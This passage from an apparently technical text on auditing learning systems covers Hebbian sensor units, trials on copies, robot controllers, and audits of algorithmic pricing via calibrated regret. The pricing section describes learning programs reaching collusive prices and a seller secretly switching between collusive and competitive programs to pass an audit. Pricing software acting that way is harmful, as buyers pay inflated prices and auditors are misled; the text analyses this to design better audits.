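Even when all its assumptions hold, a stability proof doesn't show that a learner is learning the right thing, because a stable learner can settle on the wrong answer. In the two-sensor calculation, V fell from 0.59 to 0.24 in three steps. Over the same steps, the response to the test input (1, 1) fell from 1.00 to 0.68, further below the required minimum of 1.2. The unit was converging to weights that make its output measure bending, although the equipment receiving that output is designed to use the load along the beam.

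A live monitor would show the same pattern as the F-15 simulation. Suppose the unit has settled at (0.71, 0.71) and the monitor tracks the squared distance to the nearest stable resting point for the current inputs. When the beam starts to bend, that resting point moves, and the monitor jumps from 0 to 2. After about 460 inputs at a learning rate of 0.01, it is back near zero. This fall shows that the unit has adapted to its new inputs, but an engineer who read it as successful accommodation would miss the problem with the sensor.

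The remedy is a second monitor that measures the distance from the reference version. During the three calculated steps, the squared distance from (0.71, 0.71) rises from 0.59 to 1.06, while the distance to the new resting point falls. If both monitors give small readings, the unit has settled at the version the auditor approved. If only the first monitor returns to zero, the unit has settled somewhere else, and the auditor has to test it against the written criterion.

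A novelty detector helps for the same reason, since its boundary comes from approved conditions and doesn't move as the learner changes. Its alarm should stay open even after the learning monitor's readings have settled. Liu and colleagues' procedure allows for this, because an engineer still has to judge whether the accommodation meets the aircraft's safety requirements after the curves have returned to zero.

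## Trials on copies: testing what a system would learn

A stability proof can show that a learner will settle, but not what it will have learned by then. An auditor can find out in advance by letting a copy of the system learn. This trial measures how the system's weights change with experience, whereas a test on a snapshot measures its behavior with its present weights.

Two beam units both rest at (0.71, 0.71), one with a learning rate of 0.01 and the other with 0.0001. They give the same answer to every test input but learn at different speeds. After 300 inputs from a bending beam, starting from a tilt of one part in a hundred, the first unit's response to (1, 1) has fallen from 1.41 to 0.34, while the second's is still 1.41.

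### The procedure

The auditor starts from a snapshot of everything the update rule uses, including traces and random seeds as well as weights. The steps are then:

1. Make several copies with learning switched on, and give each a designed stream of inputs.
2. Pause at regular intervals, apply the written criterion and record the result.
3. Compare the results with an untouched copy, which keeps learning from ordinary inputs, and with a frozen copy, which receives the designed stream with learning off.

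The untouched copy shows how much the system would have changed anyway. The frozen copy shows how much of a result comes from learning and how much from the new inputs alone. If the criterion requires test inputs, the auditor should present them to a duplicate of each copy and then discard the duplicate, because a copy could learn from the test inputs.

### Five streams of experience

The table shows results for the beam unit on five kinds of stream, with a learning rate of 0.01 and the usual criterion that the response to (1, 1) has a magnitude of at least 1.2. The figures are calculated from the average update, so results for individual copies would vary around them.

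| Stream | Example | Response to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service | The beam mainly stretches | Stays near 1.41 |
| Changed input statistics | The beam starts to bend | Below 1.2 after about 207 inputs, then falls to 0 |
| Rare event | One electrical spike gives the reading (20, 0), then stretching continues | 1.41 just after the spike, 1.12 about 20 inputs later, then back to 1.41 |
| Repeated one-sided input | The second gauge goes dead and every reading is (1, 0) | Below 1.2 after about 146 inputs, then settles at 1.00 |
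| Return to the original conditions | Stretching resumes after a long period of bending | Magnitude back above 1.2 after about 250 inputs, with either sign |

The spike shows why the auditor has to keep checking after an event. It makes the weights too long and tilts them, but in a direction that doesn't change the response. The response drops only later, when the forgetting term starts to shorten the weights. The response then stays below 1.2 for about 38 inputs, so it would pass a criterion that allows dips of up to 50 inputs.

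The return stream exposes a flaw in the criterion, which tests only magnitude. After a long period of bending, random fluctuations determine which way the unit tilts, so roughly half the copies should settle at (−0.71, −0.71). These copies pass, even though equipment already connected to the unit would read tension as compression.

One-sided input should have its own stream because it is the classic way to break a Hebbian rule. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) notes that unchecked Hebbian plasticity makes activity spread until the network saturates. The forgetting term in Oja's rule prevents this, so the beam unit fails less noticeably, by learning to ignore one gauge.

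Trials should also apply each disturbance at several strengths. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) compared seven rules and found that one stored the most patterns at low and intermediate input noise, while another did best at high noise. A trial at a single noise level could therefore favour the wrong rule.

Spiking networks are another reason to vary the strength. *SpikeOcc* (2026) proves that a change in the input can alter a unit's spikes only if it moves the unit's voltage across the firing threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the voltage is 0.8, a disturbance of 0.15 has no effect and one of 0.25 adds a spike. A learning rule that uses only spikes would therefore learn the same thing under the smaller disturbance as under none, and a mild trial wouldn't show what happens under a stronger one. The proof covers only this margin,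 not the general robustness of spiking networks.

### Robots that start from random weights

The best-known demonstration that a local rule can organize a whole controller comes from Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*. They did not train the weights. They gave every connection its own rule,

Δw = η (A o_i o_j + B o_i + C o_j + D),

where o_i and o_j are the activities of the sender and receiver, and let an evolutionary search choose the five constants η, A, B, C and D for each connection. The search scored each set of rules by how well the resulting controller performed. Each trial began with new random weights, and during the trial the network received no reward or error signal. Evolution acted as a central supervisor during development, but the controller had none in service.

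One task was to drive a simulated racing car using the pixels of the screen. Over 100 trials, the best Hebbian network scored an average of 872, against 711 for a network whose fixed weights came from the same kind of search. In the other task, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk as far as possible. The search used an undamaged robot and one with a damaged right front leg, and the researchers then tested the controllers on a robot with a damaged left front leg. The average distances over 100 trials were:

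| Robot | Seen during the search? | Hebbian rules | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 | 68 |

The controller with fixed weights was clearly better on the familiar bodies but nearly useless on the new one, so an auditor who tested only familiar conditions would have preferred it.

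These are the best controllers from a single evolutionary run, and Najarro and Risi report high variance on the unseen injury. They say further work is needed to explain why some evolved rules generalize and others don't.

For an audit, the random starting weights matter more than the distances. One set of rules produced a working gait from many different starting weights, and the weights kept changing while the robot walked. The distance between this robot's weights and those of a reference version would be a poor criterion, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour under one rule. The controller recovered within a few steps after the researchers set a third of its weights to zero, and in about 50 steps after they jammed its motors for 100 steps.

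#### What later work found

*Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* (Palm, Najarro and Risi, 2020) repeated the experiments with new code and more variations. On a robot with front legs 50% longer than any used in training, the Hebbian network walked 364 units on average and the fixed network 202. The standard deviations were 131 and 174, so if the distances were normally distributed, a random Hebbian trial would go farther than a random fixed one only about three times in four. In car racing, the fixed network handled the unseen variation too.

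They also questioned whether the network was learning. With a separate rule for every connection, evolution might simply store a specific pattern of movement in the rules. Palm and colleagues tried to force more general learning by making connections share rules, but those networks produced little movement. Parallel work succeeded by evolving separate rules and then merging similar ones.

Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026), in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, tested this suspicion by pausing the updates. They used the same kind of rule but divided each layer's weights by the largest one after every update, because the weights otherwise grew without limit. When the network updated at every step, its weights oscillated in time with the simulated robot's stride, and pausing the updates made the robot stumble. Dittrich and colleagues conclude that evolution had tuned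 the changing weights and the moving body as one system rather than producing a way of learning to learn.

In a second design, the network updated less often and used activity averaged over several steps. Its weights soon settled, and pausing the updates did little harm. The researchers then put a 50-kilogram pendulum, which the robot had never encountered in training, in its path. The weights changed sharply at the collision and then returned almost exactly to their earlier values, the result an auditor would hope for from a return stream.

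Najarro and Risi had found that they could freeze their robot's weights after only 30 to 80 updates and it would still perform well. Together, the two sets of results mean that an auditor can't assume a frozen copy behaves like the live system. If a controller depends on its own oscillating weights, a frozen copy would fail a test that the real robot passes. The auditor should check for this early by freezing one copy under ordinary conditions. If that copy fails, the auditor should apply the criterion to disposable copies that are still learning.

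Dittrich and colleagues also repeated the leg-injury test with different bodies. A conventional controller, trained by gradients and then fixed, did significantly better on the injuries it had trained with, while the Hebbian networks did better on two new ones. The comparison isn't equal, because the Hebbian networks had six times as many simulated training steps, but the pattern matches the one from 2020.

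### Learning or a sturdy design?

A system that copes with changed input may have learned to do so, or it may have been able to already. *Brain-inspired spike-timing plasticity for reliable label-efficient event-camera vision* (Sadoun, Sharif and Banad, 2026) describes a rare experiment that separates the two explanations. The paper's system finds drones in recordings from event cameras, which capture changes in brightness instead of full pictures. A small spiking network with 384 adjustable connections chooses one of six ways to process each recording.

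The researchers split 184 recordings chronologically, so that the later ones differed systematically from the earlier ones. They presented the later recordings one at a time and scored the system on a separate set after each. The spiking network beat a standard clustering method, which also kept adapting, by 2.03 percentage points, and it won from all 20 random starting points. When they split the recordings at random, which removed that difference, the advantage disappeared.

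Sadoun and colleagues also compared a frozen network with an otherwise identical one that kept learning in service. Continued learning changed the score by −0.13 points, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Even a frozen network with random weights had most of the advantage. Training before deployment mainly made the results more consistent across starting points. Without the frozen copy, an auditor would have approved on-device learning because of a benefit that actually came from the network's design.

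The benefit of continued learning looks much larger in *Dual-Timescale Hebbian Accumulators for Online Spiking Neural Network Decoding* (2025), which tested decoders that turn brain signals into cursor movements, using 96 simulated neurons. After 150 reaches, the researchers disrupted 90% of the neurons by changing what they responded to, compressing their firing rates or silencing them. The decoder that kept learning returned to nearly its earlier speed within 15 to 20 reaches. Two fixed neural-network decoders slowed from under 0.3 seconds per reach to more than 1.5 and stayed that slow. An auditor would still want a criterion for those 15 to 20 reaches, when the user has a decoder that works badly.

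Many robustness results do not test learning. *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (2025) tests a spiking network on noisy images after training it on clean ones and fixing its weights. Accuracy fell, as it did for a network trained by backpropagation. This is a useful snapshot test, but it does not show what the network would become if it learned from noisy images. *Threshold Modulation for Online Test-Time Adaptation of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) comes closer to a trial on copies, because its networks adapt while they receive images with 15 kinds of corruption. An auditor could use a similar set of corruptions for the stream with changed statistics.

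### How much 300 copies can prove

Suppose 300 copies go through independent streams and none fails. If each copy had a chance p of failing, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% for p = 1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

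| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The first row shows the limits of small experiments. In *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?* (2025), a robot with Hebbian learning reached its goal in every run, including runs with two or four added obstacles. But there were only a handful of runs, so the true failure rate could still be high.

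The trials also have to be independent. If the update rule uses no random numbers, 300 identical copies given the same stream will produce the same result, and the auditor has effectively run only one trial. Each copy needs a freshly drawn stream. In Najarro and Risi's car-racing experiment, the best networks reached good weights in all 100 trials, each with new starting weights. This limits the failure rate to about 3% for those particular evolved rules, but not for rules from another run of the evolutionary search.

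The limit applies only to the kinds of experience the auditor sampled, and only for as long as the trials lasted. If the auditor divides 300 copies equally among five kinds of stream, each kind gets 60 copies and a limit of 4.9%. If all the copies receive ordinary inputs, the 1% limit doesn't cover a dead gauge, however many copies there are. A trial of 100 inputs with a dead gauge would miss the beam unit's failure, which happens around input 146.

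Auditors need to insert rare events deliberately, because an event that happens once in a million inputs would turn up only about three times in 300 streams of 10,000 inputs each. They can insert one event into every stream, measure how often it causes a failure, and multiply that rate by the event's frequency in service. That frequency has to come from field records, because the trials cannot supply it.

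### Where copying fails

All of this assumes that the copy would learn what the original would. Kashif and colleagues warn that neuromorphic systems are hard to copy, which applies most strongly to analogue chips. An auditor may be able to read out every weight, but the components of analogue chips vary, so no two chips respond to the same stored weight in exactly the same way.

Such variation may or may not matter. If the copy's second input is 10% too weak, the beam unit on a stretching beam settles at about (0.78, 0.63) instead of (0.71, 0.71). The copy's response to (1, 1) also falls to about 1.34 (0.78 + 0.9 × 0.63), but it still passes. An auditor can measure the effect of variation by giving several chips the same ordinary stream before the designed ones. The spread in their results shows how large a difference must be to be meaningful.

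Timing causes a second problem, because spike-timing-dependent plasticity responds to the order of spikes. Suppose a sender normally fires 10 milliseconds before the receiver, but the test equipment delivers the sender's signal 20 milliseconds late and the receiver still fires on time. The copy will weaken a connection that the original would strengthen. The streams therefore need precise time stamps, and the auditor must check the delays in the equipment that plays them back.

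Copies are hardest to test when the environment reacts to what the system does, as with a pricing program's competitors or the ground under a walking robot. A recording contains only the reactions to the original's actions, so once a copy acts differently, the recorded inputs no longer match its behavior.

#### Simulation

A simulator can supply reactions. Bredenberg and Savin point out that simulated networks also let researchers see all activity, inputs and weights throughout learning, which no experiment on a real neural circuit allows. A simulator can also run hundreds of copies through failures that would destroy a real machine, such as those NASA simulated for the F-15.

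Good results in simulation may not carry over to the real system. In *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025) trained three types of controller for a six-legged robot in simulation. A Hebbian network and a fixed one did about equally well there, and a network with an internal memory did slightly better. With the best Hebbian controller, the real robot walked at about 7 centimetres per second, but with the other two types it barely moved in 20 seconds, so an auditor who relied on the simulator would have ranked the controllers wrongly. The researchers suggest that the other two types had adapted too closely to the simulated robot, whose weight was more evenly distributed.

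Leung and colleagues also tested Hebbian rules on a real gecko-like robot, which had trained only on simulated flat ground. It walked at about 12 centimetres per second on a flat floor, 6 on uneven blocks, 5 with one leg locked and 4 with both front legs locked. They did not run the other controllers in these conditions, so the figures show that this robot kept walking but not how much its learning helped. A few physical trials like these are the best check on a simulator. If the real robot and its simulated copy respond differently to a locked leg, the auditor has reason to doubt the simulated results for injuries that nobody can safely test on the real robot.

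#### A copy alongside the live system

The auditor can also run a copy alongside the live system, on the same inputs but with its outputs disconnected. This avoids having to invent realistic input streams. If learning is switched off in the copy, the difference between the two shows what the live system's learning has contributed.

A copy can also show what the live unit is likely to learn before it learns it. Suppose the beam began to bend 50 inputs ago, from a tilt of one part in a hundred. The live unit's response is still 1.41, and no test of its current weights would cause concern. The auditor copies the unit and feeds the copy random draws from those 50 readings, as fast as the computer allows. After roughly 160 draws, the copy's response falls below 1.2. The live unit would need about as many new readings to fall that far, so the auditor has that long to act.

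This forecast assumes that future inputs will resemble recent ones. A copy with disconnected outputs also receives inputs that reflect the live system's actions rather than its own. This makes no difference for a strain gauge, but a copy of a pricing program can show only what the program would learn from its competitors' current behaviour, not how they would respond once it acted on what it had learned.

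## Auditing many learners that nobody coordinates

An auditor cannot tell from a copy of one pricing program how its competitors would respond to it, and in a market those responses can decide the outcome. Two programs can settle on high prices even if neither contains an instruction to do so, and an auditor who examines each program alone may find nothing wrong.

Each seller in such a market has its own profit as its objective, so an auditor can score every learner separately, which was impossible for many of the systems discussed so far. But the sellers share no objective, and none of their individual objectives includes the buyers' interests. It is hard to know what good individual scores imply about the market.

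### High prices that no single rule contains

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that use Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of each price's long-run value. After each round, it moves the estimate for the price it used a small step towards the profit it made plus a discounted forecast of later profits. It usually posts the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. In these simulations the estimates also depended on what happened in the previous round, so a program could respond to a rival's price cut.

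The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Calvano and colleagues found that a period of punishment followed by a gradual return to cooperation kept prices high. The result held when they varied costs, demand and the number of sellers, and when they added uncertainty. Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that reading the source code of such programs would reveal no intent to collude. The punishment exists only in what the programs have learned about each other.

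Real markets offer some evidence too. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden changes in signs of algorithmic pricing. Stations that choose to adopt the software may differ from the rest, so the researchers used adoption by a station's headquarters to estimate the effect.

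Margins rose only at stations with competitors, according to Assad and colleagues' 2020 draft. In a working paper from the same year, Assad and colleagues report that in markets with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose 28% when both did. An audit of a single adopter could not have predicted this increase.

Researchers disagree about what the simulations prove. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) reports two objections. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined the same Q-learning algorithm in 2022 and concluded that the simulations "do not give sufficient evidence" that such algorithms systematically learn collusive strategies. Abada and Lambin showed in 2023 that outcomes that look collusive can come from imperfect exploration, where the programs try too few alternatives to discover that a lower price would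 earn more profit.

Other work supports the second objection. Hartline describes work by Banchio and Skrzypacz in which Q-learning programs reached high prices with no memory of earlier rounds, which they would need to punish a rival. In another study he reviews, programs that learned what every price would have earned came to set competitive prices, while programs that learned only what their chosen price earned did not.

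These objections affect whether the behaviour should be called collusion, but they matter less to buyers, who pay the high price either way. The petrol study cannot settle the argument because it measures margins, not what the software learned. An auditor needs a criterion that detects the high price under either explanation.

### Calibrated regret

Hartline and colleagues propose one. It asks whether a seller could have earned more by replacing each price it used with some fixed alternative, while everyone else's prices stayed as they were. Let c be the seller's cost per sale, p_t its price in round t, and x_t(p) the share of buyers who would have bought from it at price p in that round. Its profit at price p is

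u_t(p) = (p − c) x_t(p).

Let σ be a table that gives one substitute for every price. Over T rounds, calibrated regret is

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ_t [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)].

This regret can never be negative, because one possible table leaves every price unchanged. Computer scientists also call it swap regret. A seller meets the criterion if its regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

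A hypothetical seller with a cost of 0.10 always posts a price of 0.60 and sells to 40% of buyers, so its profit is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 a round. At a price of 0.50, it would have sold to 55% and earned 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22. If no other price would have earned more, its regret is 0.02 a round.

The substitution applies separately to each price because sellers may have useful information. Hotels in a business district know that demand is higher during the week, so they all charge more then. Hartline and colleagues argue that this is not collusion, even though the prices move together, because each hotel is responding to its own demand. Calibrated regret allows this pattern as long as each price is right for the days when the hotel charges it.

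#### What one seller's log can show

The formula doesn't include competitors' prices. Competitors affect the seller only by changing x_t, the demand it faces, so the auditor doesn't need their records. But regret is hard to calculate because it also depends on demand at prices the seller did not post, and the seller observes demand only at the price it posted.

The auditor can estimate demand at each price because the seller's own prices vary randomly. In each round the program assigns a probability to every price and then draws one. The log must contain those probabilities, the price drawn and the resulting sales. If the program posted 0.50 with a probability of 10% and 55% of buyers bought, the auditor enters 0.55/0.10 = 5.5 as the estimated demand at 0.50. In rounds when the program drew another price, the entry for 0.50 is zero. With on average nine zeros for each 5.5, the entries average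 0.55, which is the correct demand. This works even when demand changes from round to round, because the draw does not depend on which buyers turn up. The draw must be genuinely random, and Hartline and colleagues suggest that the seller use cryptography to prove that it was.

The audit result therefore applies to one run, not to the program as a whole. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, describe a seller that secretly tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive program, the seller passes. They prove that an auditor cannot estimate the regret averaged over both outcomes from the log, however long it is.

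#### How much data the test needs

The auditor chooses a target regret r, adds a margin of error to the estimated regret, and passes the seller if the total is at most 2r. The margin protects buyers, since a seller that has hardly varied its prices cannot pass merely because the estimate happens to be low. For k possible prices, a highest price P, an error probability α and a minimum probability π of posting each price, the stated number of rounds is

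T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

The auditor has to set r at 0.01 to fail the invented seller, whose regret is 0.02. With ten prices up to 1, an error probability of 5% and at least a 1% chance of posting each price, the formula gives about 170 billion rounds. A seller that changed its price every second would need more than 5,000 years to complete them. Even this figure looks too low, because the margin of error at this T equals r, and the proof that honest sellers pass requires a margin of r/2, which takes four times as many rounds.

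More exploration would reduce the number, but posting random prices creates regret. If each of ten prices has a 1% chance of being explored, the seller posts a random price in a tenth of all rounds, which in the worst case adds 0.10 to its regret, ten times the target.

The formula's number is sufficient under very weak assumptions about demand, so a practical test might need far fewer. In their 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is large and consider the method better suited to online markets with very frequent sales. They leave a tighter bound as an open problem. The 2024 paper also raises the question of how to audit continuously without fixing T in advance. A betting test would be the natural starting point for this.

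### The cost that the auditor cannot see

Regret depends on the seller's cost, which may be private. The auditor therefore sets a plausible range of costs, calculates the regret at each, and uses the lowest regret. For the invented seller, suppose also that 25% of buyers would have bought at a price of 0.70.

| Assumed cost | Profit at 0.50 | Profit at 0.60 (posted) | Profit at 0.70 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
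| 0.10 | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.020 |
| 0.25 | 0.138 | 0.140 | 0.113 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

If the seller claims a cost of 0.25, the regret disappears, because an extra sale is then worth less and the higher price is the better choice. Any claim between about 0.23 and 0.43 also removes the regret. A claim of 0.50 is too high, since a seller with that cost should have charged 0.70.

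This can happen even if the seller doesn't lie. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning programs configured with their true costs of 0.10 and 0.20. Over a million rounds, the programs mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, whereas the most profitable equilibrium had prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its true cost, but pass if the auditor considered a cost of 0.30 plausible.

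That comparison leaves out the margin of error. The programs posted a random price in 1% of rounds, spread over 19 prices. For a million such rounds, the formula gives a margin of about 150, although regret in this market cannot exceed 1. With the margin included, the seller would fail at every assumed cost, but so would a perfectly competitive seller that explored as little. The simulation shows that a wrong cost can hide high prices, but it doesn't show that the full test works on a log of that length.

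As a remedy, Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in the particular market. They add that regulators could require outside suppliers of pricing software to log the costs their programs are configured with. A seller could also ignore information that would have led it to lower its prices. This second loophole has no such remedy, because the seller's log would not show what it had ignored.

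### Why the weaker measure fails

Many learning algorithms guarantee a less demanding property, low best-in-hindsight regret. This means the seller earns almost as much profit as it would have by charging the best single price in every round. A regulator might be tempted to settle for this property.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, use a set of payoffs that also makes the difference between the two measures easy to see. With 400 rounds, they are:

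| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–200 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Rounds 201–400 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In this example, a program always takes the action with the highest total so far. It takes action 1 for the first 200 rounds and earns 100. It keeps taking action 1 for the next 100 rounds, losing 1 each round, until that action's total falls to zero. For the last 100 rounds it takes action 3 and earns nothing, because action 2's total has not yet recovered from its early losses.

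The program ends with zero, and no single action would have earned more over all 400 rounds, so its best-in-hindsight regret is zero. But replacing action 3 with action 2 would have earned 100 in the last 100 rounds, so its calibrated regret is 0.25 per round.

A competitor can exploit this slowness. In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues prove that there is a market in which one seller can manipulate any program of a common type, namely those that rarely use a price whose past total is clearly lower than another's. Demand in this market never changes, and neither seller has private information. Both sellers charge more than the equilibrium prices in a substantial share of the rounds, and both earn more than in any correlated equilibrium (defined below). Both still have vanishing best-in-hindsight regret, so an audit based on that measure would pass them.

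Best-in-hindsight regret, the weaker measure, is even easier to satisfy when a seller has private information. In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers compete for buyers whose valuations of each product are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first seller has a cost of 0.10 and can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the price its competitor always posts. This earns about 0.178 a round. The best single price would earn about 0.177, so the seller has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it would earn about 0.013 more if it lowered the 0.66 price to 0.60 and still charged the buyers it recognizes 0.30. Calibrated regret detects that the high price is a mistake because it is computed separately for each price.

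An auditor cannot rely on simulations to show that the weaker measure rules out high prices. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that simulated sellers of this kind reliably reached the competitive price on a grid of 15 prices. But it also proves that, in a market model with no finite monopoly price, sellers can sustain prices as high as they like without any best-in-hindsight regret.

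### The refined test

The 2024 test requires every price to have some chance of being posted, which excludes many honest sellers, such as a shop that always charges 2.99 and never 3.00. The refined test drops this requirement and assumes the worst case for prices the seller never posts. Demand cannot rise when the price does, so the auditor assumes that the seller would have sold as much at an unposted price as at the nearest lower price it does post. If there is no lower posted price, the auditor assumes that everybody would have bought. The regret calculated this way is called pessimistic regret.

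The assumption makes little difference for the shop, because 3.00 could have earned at most one cent more per sale than 2.99. It matters much more for the invented seller that only ever posts 0.60. That seller's log contains no evidence about 0.50, so the auditor has to assume that all buyers would have bought at that price. The seller's profit would then have been 0.40 instead of 0.20, so its pessimistic regret is at least 0.20, ten times its true regret. A seller can safely leave out a price only if that price would have gained little even on the most generous assumption about demand.

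Hartline and colleagues prove that a more lenient test would risk passing sellers whose regret does not vanish. They also show that if a program changes its price probabilities slowly, an auditor can use the frequencies of posted prices within a window instead of the recorded probabilities. Nobody yet has a test for whether a program changes its probabilities slowly enough.

Later work has kept the criterion. Hartline's January 2026 review restates the audit, and the July 2026 paper uses it to argue against some enacted and proposed American laws that try to stop pricing programs from exchanging information, even implicitly. In the 400-round example, a learner with no calibrated regret must earn at least 100, while the best single action earns nothing. The learner can do this only by using information from the history of play. Hartline and colleagues prove that for a broad class of learners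 this is unavoidable in some games, and conclude that a blanket ban on using such information would also ban programs that compete well. They concede that their games are worst cases and may not resemble typical markets. They propose instead testing data from deployed programs and looking harder at shared software suppliers. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) note in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* that it is still debated whether algorithmic collusion calls for intervention at all.

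### From every seller to the market

If every seller's calibrated regret vanishes, the sellers' joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of prices in which no seller can gain, on average, by replacing any of its prices with another while the others keep theirs. If a mediator drew a set of prices from this distribution and privately told each seller its own, no seller would have a reason to charge a different price.

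The proof treats each recorded round as equally likely, which makes the definition's condition for each seller the same as zero calibrated regret for that seller. If every seller's regret is at most 0.01, no seller could gain more than 0.01 a round from any table of substitutes. Checking each seller separately is enough to establish the collective property because that property is a list of conditions, one for each seller. The checks do not require the sellers to share an objective or prices to settle down.

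Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that the equilibrium is for a game played only once, where threats don't work because nobody can follow through on them. This excludes the punishments that Calvano and colleagues found.

The guarantee covers only markets in which every seller passes. Hartline and colleagues discuss a result by Arunachaleswaran and co-authors in which one seller has vanishing calibrated regret but prices are still too high, because a competitor has manipulated that seller. The audit would catch the competitor if someone audited it. A regulator who exempted small or foreign sellers would lose the guarantee for the whole market, even if every audited seller passed.

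#### Equilibrium prices can still be high

A correlated equilibrium need not be good for buyers. The simplest case is a seller without competitors, which has no regret when it charges the monopoly price. With competitors there may be several equilibria. Suppose that two sellers can each post a low or a high price, and that one seller's profit is:

| | Competitor posts low | Competitor posts high |
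|---|---|---|
| Seller posts low | 2 | 3 |
| Seller posts high | 0 | 4 |

The competitor's profits follow the same pattern. If both post the high price, each earns 4 and would earn only 3 by undercutting. If both post the low price, each earns 2 and would earn nothing by charging more. Both outcomes have zero regret, and so does a mixture in which both charge the high price at weekends and the low one during the week. The logs would pass in every case, so an auditor has to look at the prices themselves to learn which one buyers pay.

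Small allowances add to the problem because profit changes little near its maximum. In the Q-learning simulation, when the second seller posted 0.65, the first could have gained only about 0.006 a round by cutting its price from 0.60 to 0.50, yet its buyers paid 20% more at the higher price. To fail that seller, the auditor would need a target of 0.003 instead of 0.01, which takes about 11 times as much data.

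The criterion also faces a legal objection. Calibrated regret holds competitors' prices fixed, but a real seller may expect them to respond. The invented seller might have kept its price at 0.60 because a cut to 0.50 would have led its competitors to cut theirs. Hartline and colleagues cite the American judge Stephen Breyer, who doubted that a court could make a firm ignore how its rivals would probably respond to its prices. They answer that good algorithms meeting the criterion already exist, so requiring one is not a heavy burden. They see a problem with algorithms that plan for competitors' reactions, because these can settle on prices that are not a best response in any single round. This is a choice about what counts as competition, and using regret to measure whether sellers meet that standard does not justify it.

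### Cells that follow their rule

Neural cellular automata are a useful contrast because their parts have no separate objectives. Each automaton is a grid of cells, and every cell uses the same small neural network to repeatedly update its own state from its neighbours' states. Engineers usually train that network in advance against a global loss, such as the difference between the grid's pattern and a target picture. During use, the weights normally stay fixed, and no cell has access to the whole pattern.

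A much simpler automaton shows why checking the cells one by one may not be enough. Imagine 1,000 sensors in a ring, each holding 0 for "no fault" or 1 for "fault". At every step, each sensor takes the highest value among its own and its two neighbours', so one detection eventually reaches every sensor. If a single broken sensor always holds 1, the false alarm spreads by one sensor in each direction at every step and fills the ring after 500 steps, even though the other 999 sensors have followed the approved rule. An audit of 50 randomly chosen sensors would have a 95% chance of missing the broken one.

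If each sensor instead takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbors, one broken sensor in a ring of zeros doesn't change any others. But a healthy sensor between two broken ones will take on their value, and when only one sensor detects a real fault, its detection never spreads. In both designs, the effect of altering a sensor depends on how the rule passes on its value.

When each cell runs a trained neural network, this effect is harder to predict from the rule. A few altered cells may blend into the pattern, distort the area around them or change the whole pattern. The auditor has to run the full grid with altered cells in many positions and compare the resulting patterns with the approved one. Testing only random positions is a weak test if someone might tamper with the system deliberately, because an attacker would choose the most damaging cells.

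### When the whole must be measured

Local checks are enough when a claim about the whole system is a set of separate claims about its parts, or follows from such claims by calculation. For example, if each of 100 chips draws at most one watt, together they draw at most 100 watts, whatever they learn. Local checks are not enough for other claims, which depend on how the parts combine.

| Claim about the whole | Local check | Is the local check enough? |
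|---|---|---|
| Total power stays below 100 watts | Each of 100 chips stays below one watt | Yes |
| Play is close to a correlated equilibrium | Each seller has low calibrated regret at its true cost | Yes, if every seller passes |
| Buyers pay prices close to cost | The same | No, because high prices can also be an equilibrium |
| A ring of sensors reports correctly | Each sensor in a sample follows its rule | No, because one broken sensor can change the rest |

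An auditor should therefore measure the whole system directly when no learner's objective includes the people at risk, as with buyers. Direct measurement is also needed when several collective outcomes would pass the local checks, when some learners are outside the audit, or when learners cycle forever, as the two with opposing payoffs do.

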